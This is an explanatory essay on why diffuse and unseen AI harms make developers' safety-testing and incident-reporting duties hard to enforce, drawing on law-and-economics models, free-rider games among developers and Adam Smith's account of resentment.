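# How diffuse, unseen harms affect the enforceability of safety duties on AI developers

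## What makes a harm diffuse or unseen, and when is a safety duty enforceable?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have a small but growing number of safety duties, which are legal or publicly accepted obligations to limit risk, or to report, test or publish for that purpose. Some of these duties come from statute. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists three laws that require developers to report AI incidents: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027. Other duties rest on developers' public promises.

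A safety duty changes what a developer does only if breaking it is likely to leave the developer worse off than complying. Its enforceability is the likelihood that someone notices a breach, traces it to the developer and imposes a sanction heavy enough to make compliance worthwhile. Many AI harms make those steps hard. A diffuse harm is small for each person but large in total because it falls on many people. An unseen harm is one that the people affected do not notice, or do not recognise as the result of an AI system. A remedy for one may not help with the other. For example, bundling a million small claims into one lawsuit helps only once somebody knows that there is a claim.

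### Four properties of hidden harm

Suppose a developer's automated billing agent adds $3 to the bills of 10 million customers, listed under the developer's name. The harm is thinly spread but not hidden, since every customer can see the loss and knows who caused it. Very few will do anything, because $3 is not worth the hour that a complaint takes. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021), a legal analysis of AI harm in Europe, calls this the threshold problem: a person may know of a harm and still find it too small to be worth challenging.

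A large loss can also go unnoticed. Suppose a screening model rejects a strong job application because it misreads a gap in the candidate's employment. The candidate loses perhaps a year's salary. The error could be traced to the program through the employer's logs, but nobody checks them because the candidate receives a standard rejection and thinks no more of it. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) calls this an "unperceived injurious experience". Its examples include a population downwind of a nuclear test site, some of whom have cancer and do not know it, and shipyard workers who took it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath.

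A severe, obvious harm to a single person can also be impossible to trace. For example, a patient might follow the advice of a hospital's chatbot and end up in intensive care, a week after the model's supplier updated it, the chatbot's developer changed its settings, and the hospital rewrote the chatbot's instructions. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, describes how an update to a base model can introduce new errors into a product without the deploying organisation knowing, after which each participant can plausibly blame another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that even when it is clear which model was involved, outsiders may be unable to tie the harm to a particular design choice, partly because developers do not fully disclose how they manage risk. Smuha finds the same difficulty at three levels: among the components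 of a system, among the people inside the organisation that uses it, and among the many organisations that use similar systems at once.

Smuha's "knowledge gap problem" covers both victims who are unaware of a harm and victims who cannot prove its cause. The job applicant could easily identify who is responsible but does not know there is a reason to look. The hospital patient knows that something went wrong but cannot identify who is responsible. It seems better to treat these problems separately, as *No One to Blame* (2026) does in its list of conditions that defeat accountability for AI, which has separate entries for the inability to trace a causal chain through a system and the system's opacity.

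The remaining property is that a harm may so far be only a raised probability of injury. Suppose a developer skips a security test before it lets a model operate the controls of one town's waterworks, and an employee publishes the memo ordering the omission. Everyone knows who created the risk and who faces it, but the residents have so far suffered only a greater chance of contaminated water, and the contamination may never happen. This resembles uncertainty about causes, except that in those cases the injury has already happened. *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* (Shavell, 1983) considers a lung cancer that might come from medical X-rays, smoking or a chemical plant's discharges. Better evidence would help the cancer patient in court, but it would not help the residents, who can already prove what the developer did but have no injury to be compensated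 for.

Actual cases tend to mix these properties. Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where the press does not publish in English. No claimant has the money to pursue a case, no journalist reports the harm, and the lender eventually replaces the system before anyone identifies the pattern. Mengesha and colleagues call the harm diffuse, although a refused mortgage is a substantial loss for a family. The harm is hidden mostly because each applicant sees only one refusal, and the pattern is visible only across thousands of them.

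Some harms are more than the sum of individual losses. Smuha gives the example of a biased facial recognition system, which harms the person it misidentifies and, collectively, all the people of colour it scans. It also harms the interest that everyone, including people it never scans, has in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. This kind of societal harm is widely shared, and it is hard to trace because it usually appears late and through repetition. It poses much the same enforcement problem as a harm spread very thinly across many people, since it rarely gives any one person a claim.

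### Duties that need a victim and duties that do not

Some safety duties are duties to avoid harm, and a developer breaches them only when somebody gets hurt. Others are duties to take precautions, report or publish. A developer breaches these as soon as it skips a required test or fails to file a required report, even if nobody is hurt.

*Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), a survey of the economics of enforcement, gives the example of a firm that stores chemicals. The state can punish the firm for using a substandard tank, or it can wait and punish the firm if the tank bursts. In principle, both approaches deter equally well if the penalty for the substandard tank equals the expected harm and the penalty for the spill equals the actual harm. Suppose an AI developer skips a safety test, adding a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $3 billion disaster. A regulator could deter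 this with a $30 million fine for skipping the test, whereas a court that waited for the disaster would need to impose a $3 billion penalty. Many developers could not pay that much, and a firm has little reason to fear the part of a penalty that exceeds its assets.

Ease of detection can favour either approach. Polinsky and Shavell remark that it may be easier to check whether an oil shipper maintains its tanks than to find out which ship leaked, whereas a speeding driver may go unnoticed until the crash. Among AI duties, anyone can see that a developer has failed to publish a legally required document, but a test run badly on the developer's own premises may, like speeding, go unnoticed until it leads to harm. The right penalty for an omission also depends on the expected harm, which is especially hard to estimate for AI because nobody can say with much confidence how much one missing test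 raises the chance of a disaster. The $30 million figure above uses an invented probability, and a regulator's estimate might not have much better evidence behind it.

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between lawsuits after harm occurs and regulation beforehand: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether they are likely to escape suit, and what each method costs to administer. Injurers are likely to escape suit when harms are diffuse and unseen, which favours regulation. But a developer generally understands its own systems better than an official does, which probably favours lawsuits.

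Enforcement also requires that a duty exist. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), argues that EU rules address technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, but not the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems. Where that is so, there is no breach to punish, even if people can see a harm and trace it.

### The enforcement chain

Felstiner and colleagues divided the road from injury to dispute into naming (seeing that one has suffered an injury), blaming (holding someone responsible) and claiming (asking that party for a remedy). Most injuries drop out early, before any court or official hears of them. A similar chain describes the breach of a safety duty, whoever happens to enforce it:

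- *n* is the probability that someone able to raise the alarm notices the breach.
- *t* is the probability that, once noticed, somebody traces the breach to the developer.
- *a* is the probability that, once traced, a victim or an authority acts on it successfully.
- *F* is the sanction that follows, in money.

Each probability takes the earlier steps as given, so they multiply, and the expected penalty is *n* × *t* × *a* × *F*. Let *R* be the trade and reputation that the developer can expect to lose through the breach, and *c* the cost of compliance. For a developer that cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, compliance pays when

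*n* × *t* × *a* × *F* + *R* > *c*

Harms that are hard to notice lower *n*, harms that are hard to trace lower *t*, and harms that are thinly spread mainly lower *a*. A harm that is still only a probability has no victim to notice it or sue, so it lowers both *n* and *a* unless an inspector or insider takes the victim's place. Breaches of duties to report or publish are easy to trace because the law places those duties on a particular firm, so *t* is close to 1 once somebody notices that a report is missing. *R* also depends on noticing and tracing, but much less on *a*, because customers can abandon a firm over a scandal that never reaches court.

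Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, models how a firm's precautions depend on its chance of being sued and its assets. The firm spends *x* on care, and the chance of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises. If an accident does harm *h*, the socially optimal level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. But the firm faces a suit only with probability *q*, and it cannot pay more than its assets, *y*. It therefore minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*), taking the care that would be right for an accident of size *q* × min(*h*, *y*). Shavell notes that *q* may fall below 1 because the harm is hard to trace or highly dispersed. If *q* is 0.06 and the firm has enough assets to pay in full, a firm that could do $30 million of damage takes the care appropriate to $1.8 million.

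An authority's mistakes also weaken deterrence, and Polinsky and Shavell point out that penalising the innocent weakens it as much as clearing the guilty, because a firm that may be penalised either way gains less by complying. If an authority clears a fifth of the guilty firms it investigates and penalises a fifth of the innocent ones, only three-fifths of the deterrent remains. Both errors seem likely when several companies have contributed to one product.

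### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, two breaches each cause $30 million of harm, and the developer could have avoided each one by spending $5 million. The sanction for each is $1 million, and *R* is zero for now.

| Breach | *n* | *t* | *a* | Chance of sanction | Expected penalty | Sanction needed to make compliance pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.684 | $684,000 | above $7.3 million |
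| Diffuse | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.06 | $60,000 | above $83.3 million |

The conspicuous breach carries more than eleven times the expected penalty of the diffuse one, but either breach would still cost the developer less than compliance. If every diffuse breach came to light (*n* = 1), the expected penalty would rise from $60,000 to $200,000. If tracing and action were also certain, it would reach $1 million, still $4 million less than the cost of compliance. Visibility can therefore make the duty enforceable only if it also leads to a heavier sanction or costs the developer at least $4 million in lost business and reputation.

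In theory, a legislature could make up for poor visibility with very large fines. Under the standard result, which Polinsky and Shavell trace back to Jeremy Bentham, the fine should equal the harm divided by the probability that the fine is imposed. For $30 million of harm, the fine would be about $44 million for the conspicuous breach and $500 million for the diffuse one. The larger fine may exceed what the developer owns. The legislature would also need to know that the probability is 0.06, and nobody can know this for unseen breaches, because any count leaves out the breaches that escaped notice.

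Some evidence suggests that firms attend to harms roughly as the formula predicts. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, with the risks that companies disclose to American investors. The filings covered the kinds of risk behind 67% of system failures, but only 2% of harms to areas such as democratic processes and the information ecosystem. They interpret this to mean that a harm enters the filings once somebody can make the company pay for it. They observed disclosures, not costs, so some of the harms missing from the filings may have been expensive for companies, but the pattern is what one would expect if *a* were close to zero for harms that fall on everybody.

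The example has so far taken *n*, *t* and *a* as given, but they depend largely on how a loss is distributed. If one firm loses $30 million, its accountants notice the loss, its engineers look for the cause, and its directors could reasonably spend several million dollars trying to recover the money. The total is the same if 10 million people lose $3 each, but none of them has reason to spend more than $3 finding out what happened.

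Stopping the overcharge is then a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Public goods encourage free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while others pay for it. If an action against the developer cost $500,000, five cents from each customer would pay for it and save each of them $3. But a customer who keeps the five cents still saves the $3 if the others pay, and if they don't, that five cents would not have funded the action anyway.

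## Why do developers gain too little from safety work and incident disclosure?

David Hume described the customers' difficulty in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes as an early and explicit statement of it. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own together, because each can easily tell what the other has in mind and knows that the project ends if he fails to do his part. Hume thought a thousand people could not manage it. They would find it hard to agree on so complicated a plan and harder to carry it out, because each would look for an excuse to avoid the trouble and expense and "lay the whole burden on others".

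A few firms do most of the world's advanced AI development, so in number they are closer to the two neighbours than to the thousand. But the neighbours own the meadow, so they get the full value of draining it. When a developer makes its model safer, it gets only some of the benefit. Some goes to its competitors, and often most goes to people who have no dealings with either.

### Five developers

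Suppose five developers sell similar chatbots, and each can do a piece of safety work, such as stopping its chatbot from inventing medical advice. The work costs the developer that does it $10 million. It saves each of the five developers $4 million, because fewer scandals mean fewer lawsuits and less public hostility toward the whole industry. It also saves the public $30 million.

A firm that does the work spends $10 million and gets back $4 million, so it loses $6 million whatever the other firms do. If the other four have all done their share, the fifth saves $16 million without spending anything. Doing its own share would raise the saving to $20 million but cost $10 million, leaving it with $10 million instead of $16 million. So no firm does the work, although $10 million of it would have produced $50 million of benefit.

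A pact among the five developers solves this. If all of them do the work, each pays $10 million, saves $20 million and ends up $10 million better off. The pact must be enforceable, because any member could gain $6 million by quietly dropping out.

If the cost rose to $25 million, each firm in the pact would pay more than the $20 million it saved, so all five would refuse. Each piece of work would still produce twice its cost in benefits, but $30 million of that would go to people outside the pact.

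| Cost of one firm's safety work | Would a firm pay on its own? | Would the five pay under a pact? | Would society gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $4 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $4 million to $20 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| $20 million to $50 million | No | No | Yes |
| Over $50 million | No | No | No |

Cooperation among developers therefore helps with work costing $4 million to $20 million but not with work costing $20 million to $50 million. Although these figures are invented, the second range widens as more of the harm falls on strangers. It is probably very wide for damage to democratic processes or the information ecosystem, which Allmendinger and colleagues found almost absent from companies' risk disclosures to investors.

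An outside penalty could make up the difference. If the work costs $25 million, a developer acting alone would do it only if the expected penalty for skipping it exceeded $21 million. With the 0.06 chance of a sanction in the earlier example of a diffuse breach, the sanction would have to exceed $350 million. If the five firms could reliably bind one another, an expected penalty of just over $5 million each would make the pact worth signing, which would take a sanction of only about $83 million. A pact can therefore make the necessary penalties much smaller, but expensive safety work still needs enforcement.

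### The weakest firm and the best one

In this model, every firm's work counts equally and the benefits add up. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) points out that some kinds of safety depend instead on the weakest participant, and others on a single breakthrough. The incentives differ in each case.

Suppose the five firms sell voice generators, and the safety work is blocking imitations of real people without their consent. If one firm skips this work, scammers will use its product, and the other four will have spent their money for nothing. Each firm saves its $20 million only if all five do the work.

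This removes the temptation to free-ride, because a firm that drops out saves $10 million in costs but loses its own $20 million benefit. Each firm still needs confidence in the others. If a firm thinks each of the other four is 90% likely to do the work, and that their decisions are independent, the chance that all four will is about 66%. Its own contribution is then worth about $13.1 million, which exceeds the cost, so it does the work. At 80% each, the chance falls to 41% and the contribution is worth $8.2 million, so the firm stays out and all five lose the benefit. Credible evidence that the others have done their part could therefore be more valuable than a subsidy. But if one firm faces unusually high costs, such as $22 million, the other four would gain by paying it the missing $2 million.

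Blomquist and colleagues compare this situation to disease control, in which an outbreak in one poorly monitored place can spread everywhere. They suggest that every country where anyone develops or deploys AI therefore needs basic safety and monitoring.

A breakthrough works differently. Suppose one firm could find a reliable way to prove that a program behaves as intended, and a second discovery of the same kind would add nothing. If the work cost $10 million and saved each of five firms $4 million, no firm would pay for it alone, but the five could split the bill and pay $2 million each. If one firm were so large that it would save $12 million by itself, it would fund the whole project even if the others paid nothing.

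But the public benefits only if the developer that discovers a method shares it, and it might not want to. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which advances in safety often also make AI systems more capable. For example, better tools for understanding what happens inside a model help with oversight and may also help to build a stronger model. The developer then has a private reason both to do the research and to keep the results to itself.

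Diffuse harms mostly seem to follow the additive pattern, where free-riding is most tempting. If several companies' chatbots each add some false text to the internet, one company's care or carelessness changes the total only a little.

### Racing against competitors

Safety work also takes time. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that this delay can be a large part of what a company loses by doing safety work. The first company to release a new kind of system may win customers who find it hard to switch, and it gets first pick of scarce data, hardware and talent. If one company cuts its testing to move faster, its rivals become less likely to release first, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. All three authors listed OpenAI as their affiliation, so they were describing pressures on their own employer.

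They acknowledge that coming first may not matter much in AI. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and wait to see what customers want, and some studies of other industries find that coming later is often better. The argument is meant for the more pessimistic case, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

Drug companies also want to reach the market early, but most don't abandon safety tests to compete. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already penalize companies in established industries for their failures. They expect AI developers to be held accountable for less of the harm they cause. Buyers struggle to judge how safe a complex model is, and the developer and the regulator may not know either, because neural networks are hard to interpret. The people harmed are often not the buyers. For example,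 a court system might buy a program that predicts which defendants will reoffend, and the defendants suffer if it is biased. Some social harms, such as a loss of trust in online sources, may be too "complex and diffuse" to hold any one company liable easily. Others might be too large for a company or its insurer to cover.

Askell and colleagues also observed that little regulation was aimed at AI. That observation is out of date now that incident-reporting laws exist. But new duties don't by themselves make harms easier to notice or trace, so the rest of their argument still seems to apply.

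Askell and colleagues use a simple two-player game to explain when companies will cooperate anyway. The figures below are invented and show one firm's profit, in millions of dollars, when it and a rival each decide whether to test a model properly before release.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | 10 | 2 |
| Firm skips | 12 | 4 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm earns $2 million more by skipping the tests. The rival is in the same position, so both skip and earn $4 million each, when they could have earned $10 million each by testing. Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely:

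- *High trust*: the firm is more confident that its rival will test.
- *Shared upside*: both firms gain more when both test (the 10 rises).
- *Low exposure*: a firm loses less if it tests and its rival doesn't (the 2 rises).
- *Low advantage*: a firm gains less by skipping while its rival tests (the 12 falls).
- *Shared downside*: both firms do worse when both skip (the 4 falls).

With these figures, trust alone doesn't help, because a firm earns more by skipping tests even if its rival is certain to test. But suppose getting ahead is worth less than the firm thought, so that skipping while the rival tests earns $9 million instead of $12 million. If *p* is the probability that the rival tests, the expected payoff in millions of dollars is 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) for testing and 9*p* + 4(1 − *p*) for skipping. Testing earns more when *p* is above two-thirds, so the firm's trust in its rival can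 now determine whether it tests.

A penalty for skipping testing lowers both payoffs from skipping, the 12 and the 4. If the expected penalty exceeds $2 million, testing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The conspicuous breach in the earlier example has a 0.684 chance of being sanctioned, so a sanction of about $3 million would be enough, while the diffuse breach would require more than $33 million.

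Hidden harms also weaken developers' non-legal reasons to cooperate on safety. If a harm never affects the industry, developers have little shared downside to avoid. Developers also have less reason to trust each other when they can't check each other's conduct, and Askell and colleagues note that a company may be unable to tell whether another is keeping to an agreement. In most industries, companies that deal with each other repeatedly can punish a cheat by withdrawing their own cooperation, but they can't do this over a skipped test that they never hear about.

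### Small groups and large ones

A more formal model supports Hume's claim about numbers. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) simulated a population of 100 AI researchers divided into groups of 1 to 20, which might represent laboratories or university departments. Each researcher either gives up a fraction of their resources to follow an ethical norm or ignores it. If enough members of a group follow the norm, nobody loses anything more. If too few do, there is some chance that everyone in the group, including those who followed the norm, loses a fraction of what they have left. Researchers occasionally compare themselves with a randomly chosen member of the population, and are more likely to copy that person if that person is doing better.

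A researcher gains less from following the norm in a large group, because one person's choice is less likely to decide whether the group fails. Suppose following the norm takes 10% of a researcher's resources, a group fails unless at least half its members follow it, and everybody loses 50% on average if the group fails. Half of all researchers currently follow the norm. In a group of five, one person's choice decides the outcome only when exactly two of the other four follow the norm, which happens 37.5% of the time. Following it therefore prevents an average loss of 18.75%, which is more than the 10% it takes. In a group of twenty, one person's choice decides the outcome only when exactly nine of the other nineteen follow the norm, which happens 17.6% of the time. The average loss prevented is then only 8.8%, so the researcher does better by ignoring the norm.

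In LaCroix and Mohseni's model, larger groups and higher costs always make cooperation less attractive, while a more probable or more serious loss makes it more attractive. Even a low cost does not guarantee success. LaCroix and Mohseni recommend seeking agreements among small, voluntary groups and starting with a few modest commitments instead of a long list of principles.

The model is very simple, and LaCroix and Mohseni describe its results as tentative hypotheses that need to be combined with real evidence. Its players are individual researchers, there is no punishment for breaking the norm, and everyone who chooses to cooperate is assumed to do so. Two other assumptions matter for hidden harms. First, the loss from failure falls on the group itself, so harm to strangers affects nobody's choice unless it comes back to the group. Second, people respond to the risk they perceive. LaCroix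 and Mohseni warn that cooperation can fail because people underestimate a risk, and the perceived risk of a harm that nobody notices may be close to zero.

Five developers are few enough that they could probably agree on a safety standard that served them all, and about as easily agree to lobby against one that didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related argument by the economist Mancur Olson that tightly organised minorities in a democracy tend to prevail over larger, looser majorities. If the developers lobby against a rule that would protect millions of people from a small harm each, those people will have the same trouble organising a response as Hume's thousand had in agreeing to drain the meadow.

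### Disclosing an incident

A firm may gain nothing from disclosing an incident, because it has already learned the lesson, whereas a firm that does safety work in the five-developer model gets $4 million back.

Suppose a developer discovers that its customer-service agent has been revealing fragments of other people's conversations. It can fix the fault quietly, or fix it and publish an account of what went wrong. Publishing costs it $6 million. People who had no idea of the leak may sue, some customers will leave, and attackers may learn about a weakness that other products still have. The account saves each of the four rival developers $3 million, because they can avoid the same mistake, and saves the public $20 million. The total benefit is $32 million, but the developer receives none of it. If anything, the developer loses more than $6 million, since it has also helped its competitors.

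Real disclosures might cost much more or less than this. More generally, as Blomquist and colleagues put it, safety knowledge becomes more valuable as more people contribute to it and share it, while whoever produces it bears the cost.

Disclosure also costs a developer more when the harm was well hidden. A developer that announces its own breach ensures that somebody notices it and can trace it, so *n* and *t* both become 1. For the conspicuous breach in the earlier example, this raises the expected penalty from $684,000 to $800,000. For the diffuse breach, the expected penalty rises more than sixfold, from $60,000 to $400,000. The incentive to keep quiet is therefore strongest when nobody else is likely to find out, unless the law offers lower penalties to firms that report themselves.

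Developers could agree to share incident reports with each other. If each of the five had one incident to report, each would pay $6 million to disclose its own and save $12 million by learning from the other four. They could also withhold the reports from any firm that doesn't contribute. This applies Olson's argument that groups can overcome free-riding by attaching a private benefit to contributing, as when a trade union offers its members cheaper insurance. But it is hard to know whom to exclude, because a firm with nothing to report looks exactly like a firm that is hiding something.

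The five would also have good reason to share the reports only with each other. If customers and courts never see them, disclosure costs much less than $6 million and each firm still gets its $12 million. Economists call shared reports of this kind a club good, which many people can use at once but outsiders can be kept from using. The public would still benefit somewhat, because the firms would make fewer mistakes. But neither the people whose conversations leaked nor a regulator would be more likely to find out. Sharing incidents within the industry could therefore make products safer without making the developers' duties any easier to enforce.

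### Who should pay for a public good?

Blomquist and colleagues think it is reasonable to see AI safety as a responsibility of the leading developers and the most powerful states. They worry that calling it a global public good could dilute that responsibility, because people can easily move from saying that safety benefits everyone to saying that everyone is responsible for it. It could also discourage companies from investing, if they come to expect that they will have to give away what they discover. They see some merit in building national and regional rules first, partly because this keeps it clear who is responsible for what. They give the example of nuclear safety, where the Three Mile Island accident led to reforms in the United States before it contributed to international standards.

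The paper is a conceptual analysis by sixteen authors, who do not all endorse every point in it, and it does not measure whether the language of public goods has weakened anyone's accountability. But the concern that it could do so seems justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between contributing to a public good, as volunteers for military service do, and refraining from doing damage, as a factory does when it limits its pollution. Much of a developer's safety work is like the factory's. In the five-developer model, for example, the $30 million that the public saves is harm that the developers' own products would otherwise have caused. Few people would say that a factory's neighbours should pay for its filters because everyone in the town benefits from clean air.

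Some safety work, such as basic research into how neural networks function, might prevent harm from systems that the researchers had nothing to do with. It is easier to argue that governments or the whole industry should share the cost of this work, but developers could use that argument to avoid paying for ordinary testing of their own products. Diffuse harms make this easier. If five firms' chatbots have all contributed to a loss of trust in what people read online, each firm can call this a problem for the industry.

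### Customers, insurers, reputation and staff

Developers do have commercial reasons to be careful. Askell and colleagues set out the standard argument from the economics of product safety. If customers know how safe a product is, they will pay more for a safe one and avoid a dangerous one, and a company that expects to last will want to protect its reputation. Under those conditions, the market might make products safe enough without much help from regulators or courts.

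The safety work in the earlier example costs $25 million and returns only $4 million to the developer, so skipping it saves $21 million. Suppose that customers would withdraw $30 million of business if they learned that the developer had skipped it, whether the breach was conspicuous or diffuse. For the conspicuous breach, there is an 85.5% chance that somebody will notice it and trace it to the developer. The expected loss of business is then about $25.7 million, which is more than the saving, so the developer does the work even if no court or regulator ever acts. For the diffuse breach, the chance is 15% and the expected loss is $4.5 million, so the developer skips the work.

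Customers strongly influence developers when they suffer the harm themselves, can see what caused it, and can switch to another supplier. A company whose coding assistant deletes its database will probably switch within the week. But the lender in the earlier credit-scoring example may have no complaint, because the people harmed don't pay for the model.

Insurers face a similar limit. An insurer that has to pay for a developer's accidents has good reason to charge careless developers more, or to insist on particular tests before covering them. But if the victims never realise that they have a claim, the insurer loses nothing and has no reason to raise the premium. At the other extreme, a catastrophe could cost more than any insurer could pay. Insurance seems most useful for harms that are visible, traceable and moderately large.

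A scandal at one developer can also damage the others, which gives the whole industry a reason to want higher standards. This benefit is already included in the $4 million that each firm in the five-developer model saves when any of them does the work. A shared reputation also gives companies a reason to conceal incidents as well as prevent them, because the reputation suffers when the public hears about an incident.

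Industries have sometimes managed to police themselves. Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them, with Responsible Care, the American chemicals industry's programme. Observers generally consider the nuclear body more successful. One possible reason is that it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the programme and impose meaningful sanctions. Responsible Care has no such agreement. Another reason might be that a serious reactor accident is very hard to miss, whereas people can be exposed to a chemical for years without knowing. Two programmes are limited evidence, but both explanations suggest that an AI industry body would struggle with unseen harms unless an outsider could check its members' work.

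Staff are the most promising exception, because they may know about a breach that no outsider can see. Askell and colleagues point out that employees of technology companies have shown strong concern about the social effects of what they build, and warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can become self-fulfilling. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which people's willingness to contribute fades as groups get larger, and notes that many people hate to be the "sucker" who contributes while others free-ride. A team that delays its release by a month to run more tests, then watches a rival launch without them, may be less willing to do it again. Staff also can't see every harm. An engineer who knows that her colleagues skipped a test can object, but she may not know that the finished product treats one group of users slightly worse than another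 if nobody has compared their records.

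## Why is sympathy with victims not enough to enforce these duties?

An engineer who objects to a skipped test is usually defending strangers. People with no connection to a case can also object on strangers' behalf, and some will work hard to see a wrongdoer punished. If enough people reacted this way to a breach, a developer might lose customers or face determined officials, even if no victim had any reason to spend an hour on a complaint.

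The Scottish philosopher Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), tried to explain why people sympathize with victims. If he was right, this sympathy will often be weak for diffuse and unseen harms, where victims most need others to act for them.

### How bystanders come to want punishment

Adam Smith used "sympathy" to mean sharing any of another person's feelings, not only sorrow, by imagining oneself in their place. He used "resentment" to mean the anger at an injury that prompts people to punish whoever caused it. A bystander who sees one man injure another imagines being the injured man, feels a weaker version of his resentment, and so approves of punishing the attacker. According to Stalley's *Adam Smith and the Theory of Punishment* (2012), Smith's theory is that we think a punishment deserved only as far as an impartial spectator, someone with no personal tie to the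 victim, would go along with the victim's resentment.

A spectator imagines being both the victim and the person who did the harm, and cannot share the victim's resentment if the other person's motives seem proper. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a diabetic customer to take a dangerous dose of insulin. If the developer tested the chatbot carefully and a freak combination of questions caused the error, a spectator will pity the customer but probably won't want to punish the developer. If the developer saw the same error in testing and released the chatbot anyway to meet a deadline, the spectator probably will want to punish it.

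Smith distinguished resentment from dislike. Someone who hates a man might be pleased to hear that he had died in an accident, but someone who resents an injury wants the offender to suffer for that injury and to know that this is the reason. The distinction seems relevant to AI companies, which many people distrust in a general way. A person who dislikes a developer may enjoy reading about its financial troubles without caring whether anyone enforces its duty to file a report.

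Bystanders can resent a harm even when the victim does not. Smith observed that we resent a murder on behalf of the dead man, who feels nothing. Similarly, an auditor who read the screening model's logs in the earlier example could be angry on behalf of the job applicant who never suspected an error. An unseen harm therefore fails to arouse sympathy only while it is hidden from bystanders as well as victims.

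Diffuse harms arouse sympathy less easily. Adam Smith thought our concern for a multitude is made up of our concern for the individuals in it, just as we mind losing one guinea for its own sake and not because it was part of a thousand. A bystander considering a $3 overcharge on 10 million bills would start by imagining one customer who has lost $3, and would find little to resent.

This does not prove that people will ignore the overcharge, because ten million small concerns could add up to a very large one. Smith did not say how well people add such concerns together, but psychologists have more recent evidence on that question.

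### Carelessness that hurts nobody

Many safety duties require developers to take precautions, and a developer can neglect a precaution for years before anybody gets hurt. Smith's example is a man who throws a large stone over a wall into a public street without warning anyone or looking where it will land. He deserves some punishment even if the stone hits nobody, because he has shown contempt for other people's safety. If the stone killed someone, the old law of Scotland allowed the courts to execute him. Smith found this excessive but not wholly out of line with our feelings, whereas executing him for the same conduct when the stone hit nobody would shock everyone.

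Smith described two milder degrees of carelessness as well. The AI examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from him.

| Degree of carelessness | Reaction if nobody gets hurt | Reaction if somebody gets hurt | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contempt for other people's safety | Some punishment | Severe punishment | Releasing a model after it has failed a safety test |
| Too little care, but no less than the person takes over their own safety | Blame without punishment | Compensation | Using an outdated checklist for every test, including tests of the company's own internal tools |
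| Failing to be extremely cautious | No blame | Often compensation | Not foreseeing a very unusual use |

In every row the reaction is stronger if somebody gets hurt. Smith thought this inconsistent, because nearly everyone agrees in the abstract that we should judge people by what they intended and not by results that depend on luck. But he also saw a use for it. If bad intentions made us as angry as bad actions, courts would punish people for their thoughts and nobody would be safe. This is a good reason not to punish thoughts, but it does little to excuse a developer that skips a test, since a regulator can establish that there was no test without knowing what the developer intended.

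Smith's account predicts that the town whose waterworks run on an untested model will feel some anger when the memo comes out and far more if the water makes people ill. Suppose a hundred developers each skip a similar test, and each omission has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. On average, one developer will cause a disaster and attract nearly all the anger, while the other ninety-nine, though just as careless, attract very little. A penalty heavy enough to make up for this may again be more than the unlucky developer can pay.

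Smith noted that treason is an exception. Governments punish it at the planning stage, often as severely as the completed crime, because the sovereign is the injured party and judges its own case. Perhaps something similar happens on a small scale when a company lies to a regulator. The officials have their own injury to resent, and might pursue the lie more eagerly than a badly run test. If so, a duty to report truthfully would be easier to enforce than a duty to test well, although officials would still need to discover the lie.

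### The sleeping sentinel

Smith's more extreme example of an offence without a victim is a sentinel who falls asleep on watch. Military law condemns him to death because his carelessness might have endangered the whole army. Smith accepted that this punishment could be necessary, and even called it just, but he thought a humane person could approve of it only with an effort, by keeping the safety of the many in mind. Such a person would see the sentinel as unlucky and be glad to save him, but would be furious if a murderer escaped punishment.

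Smith put breaches of "civil police" in the same category. In his day the phrase covered the regulation of trade, farming and manufacturing. These breaches hurt no particular person directly, but people believe they could eventually cause serious inconvenience or disorder. An AI developer's breaches of its duties to test its models and report incidents seem to belong here too. This is an inference, since neither Smith nor the scholars who have debated the sentinel were writing about AI companies.

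The comparison is imperfect, since a developer usually loses money rather than a life. A developer that skips a test to launch a week earlier has also made a choice, whereas the sentinel was overcome by tiredness. Smith thought that people who injure us often enrage us less by the damage they do than by how little they seem to care about us, and the developer looks worse than the sentinel in this respect. A company is also harder to pity than a soldier, so people would probably accept a fine for a missing test more readily than they would accept the sentinel's execution.

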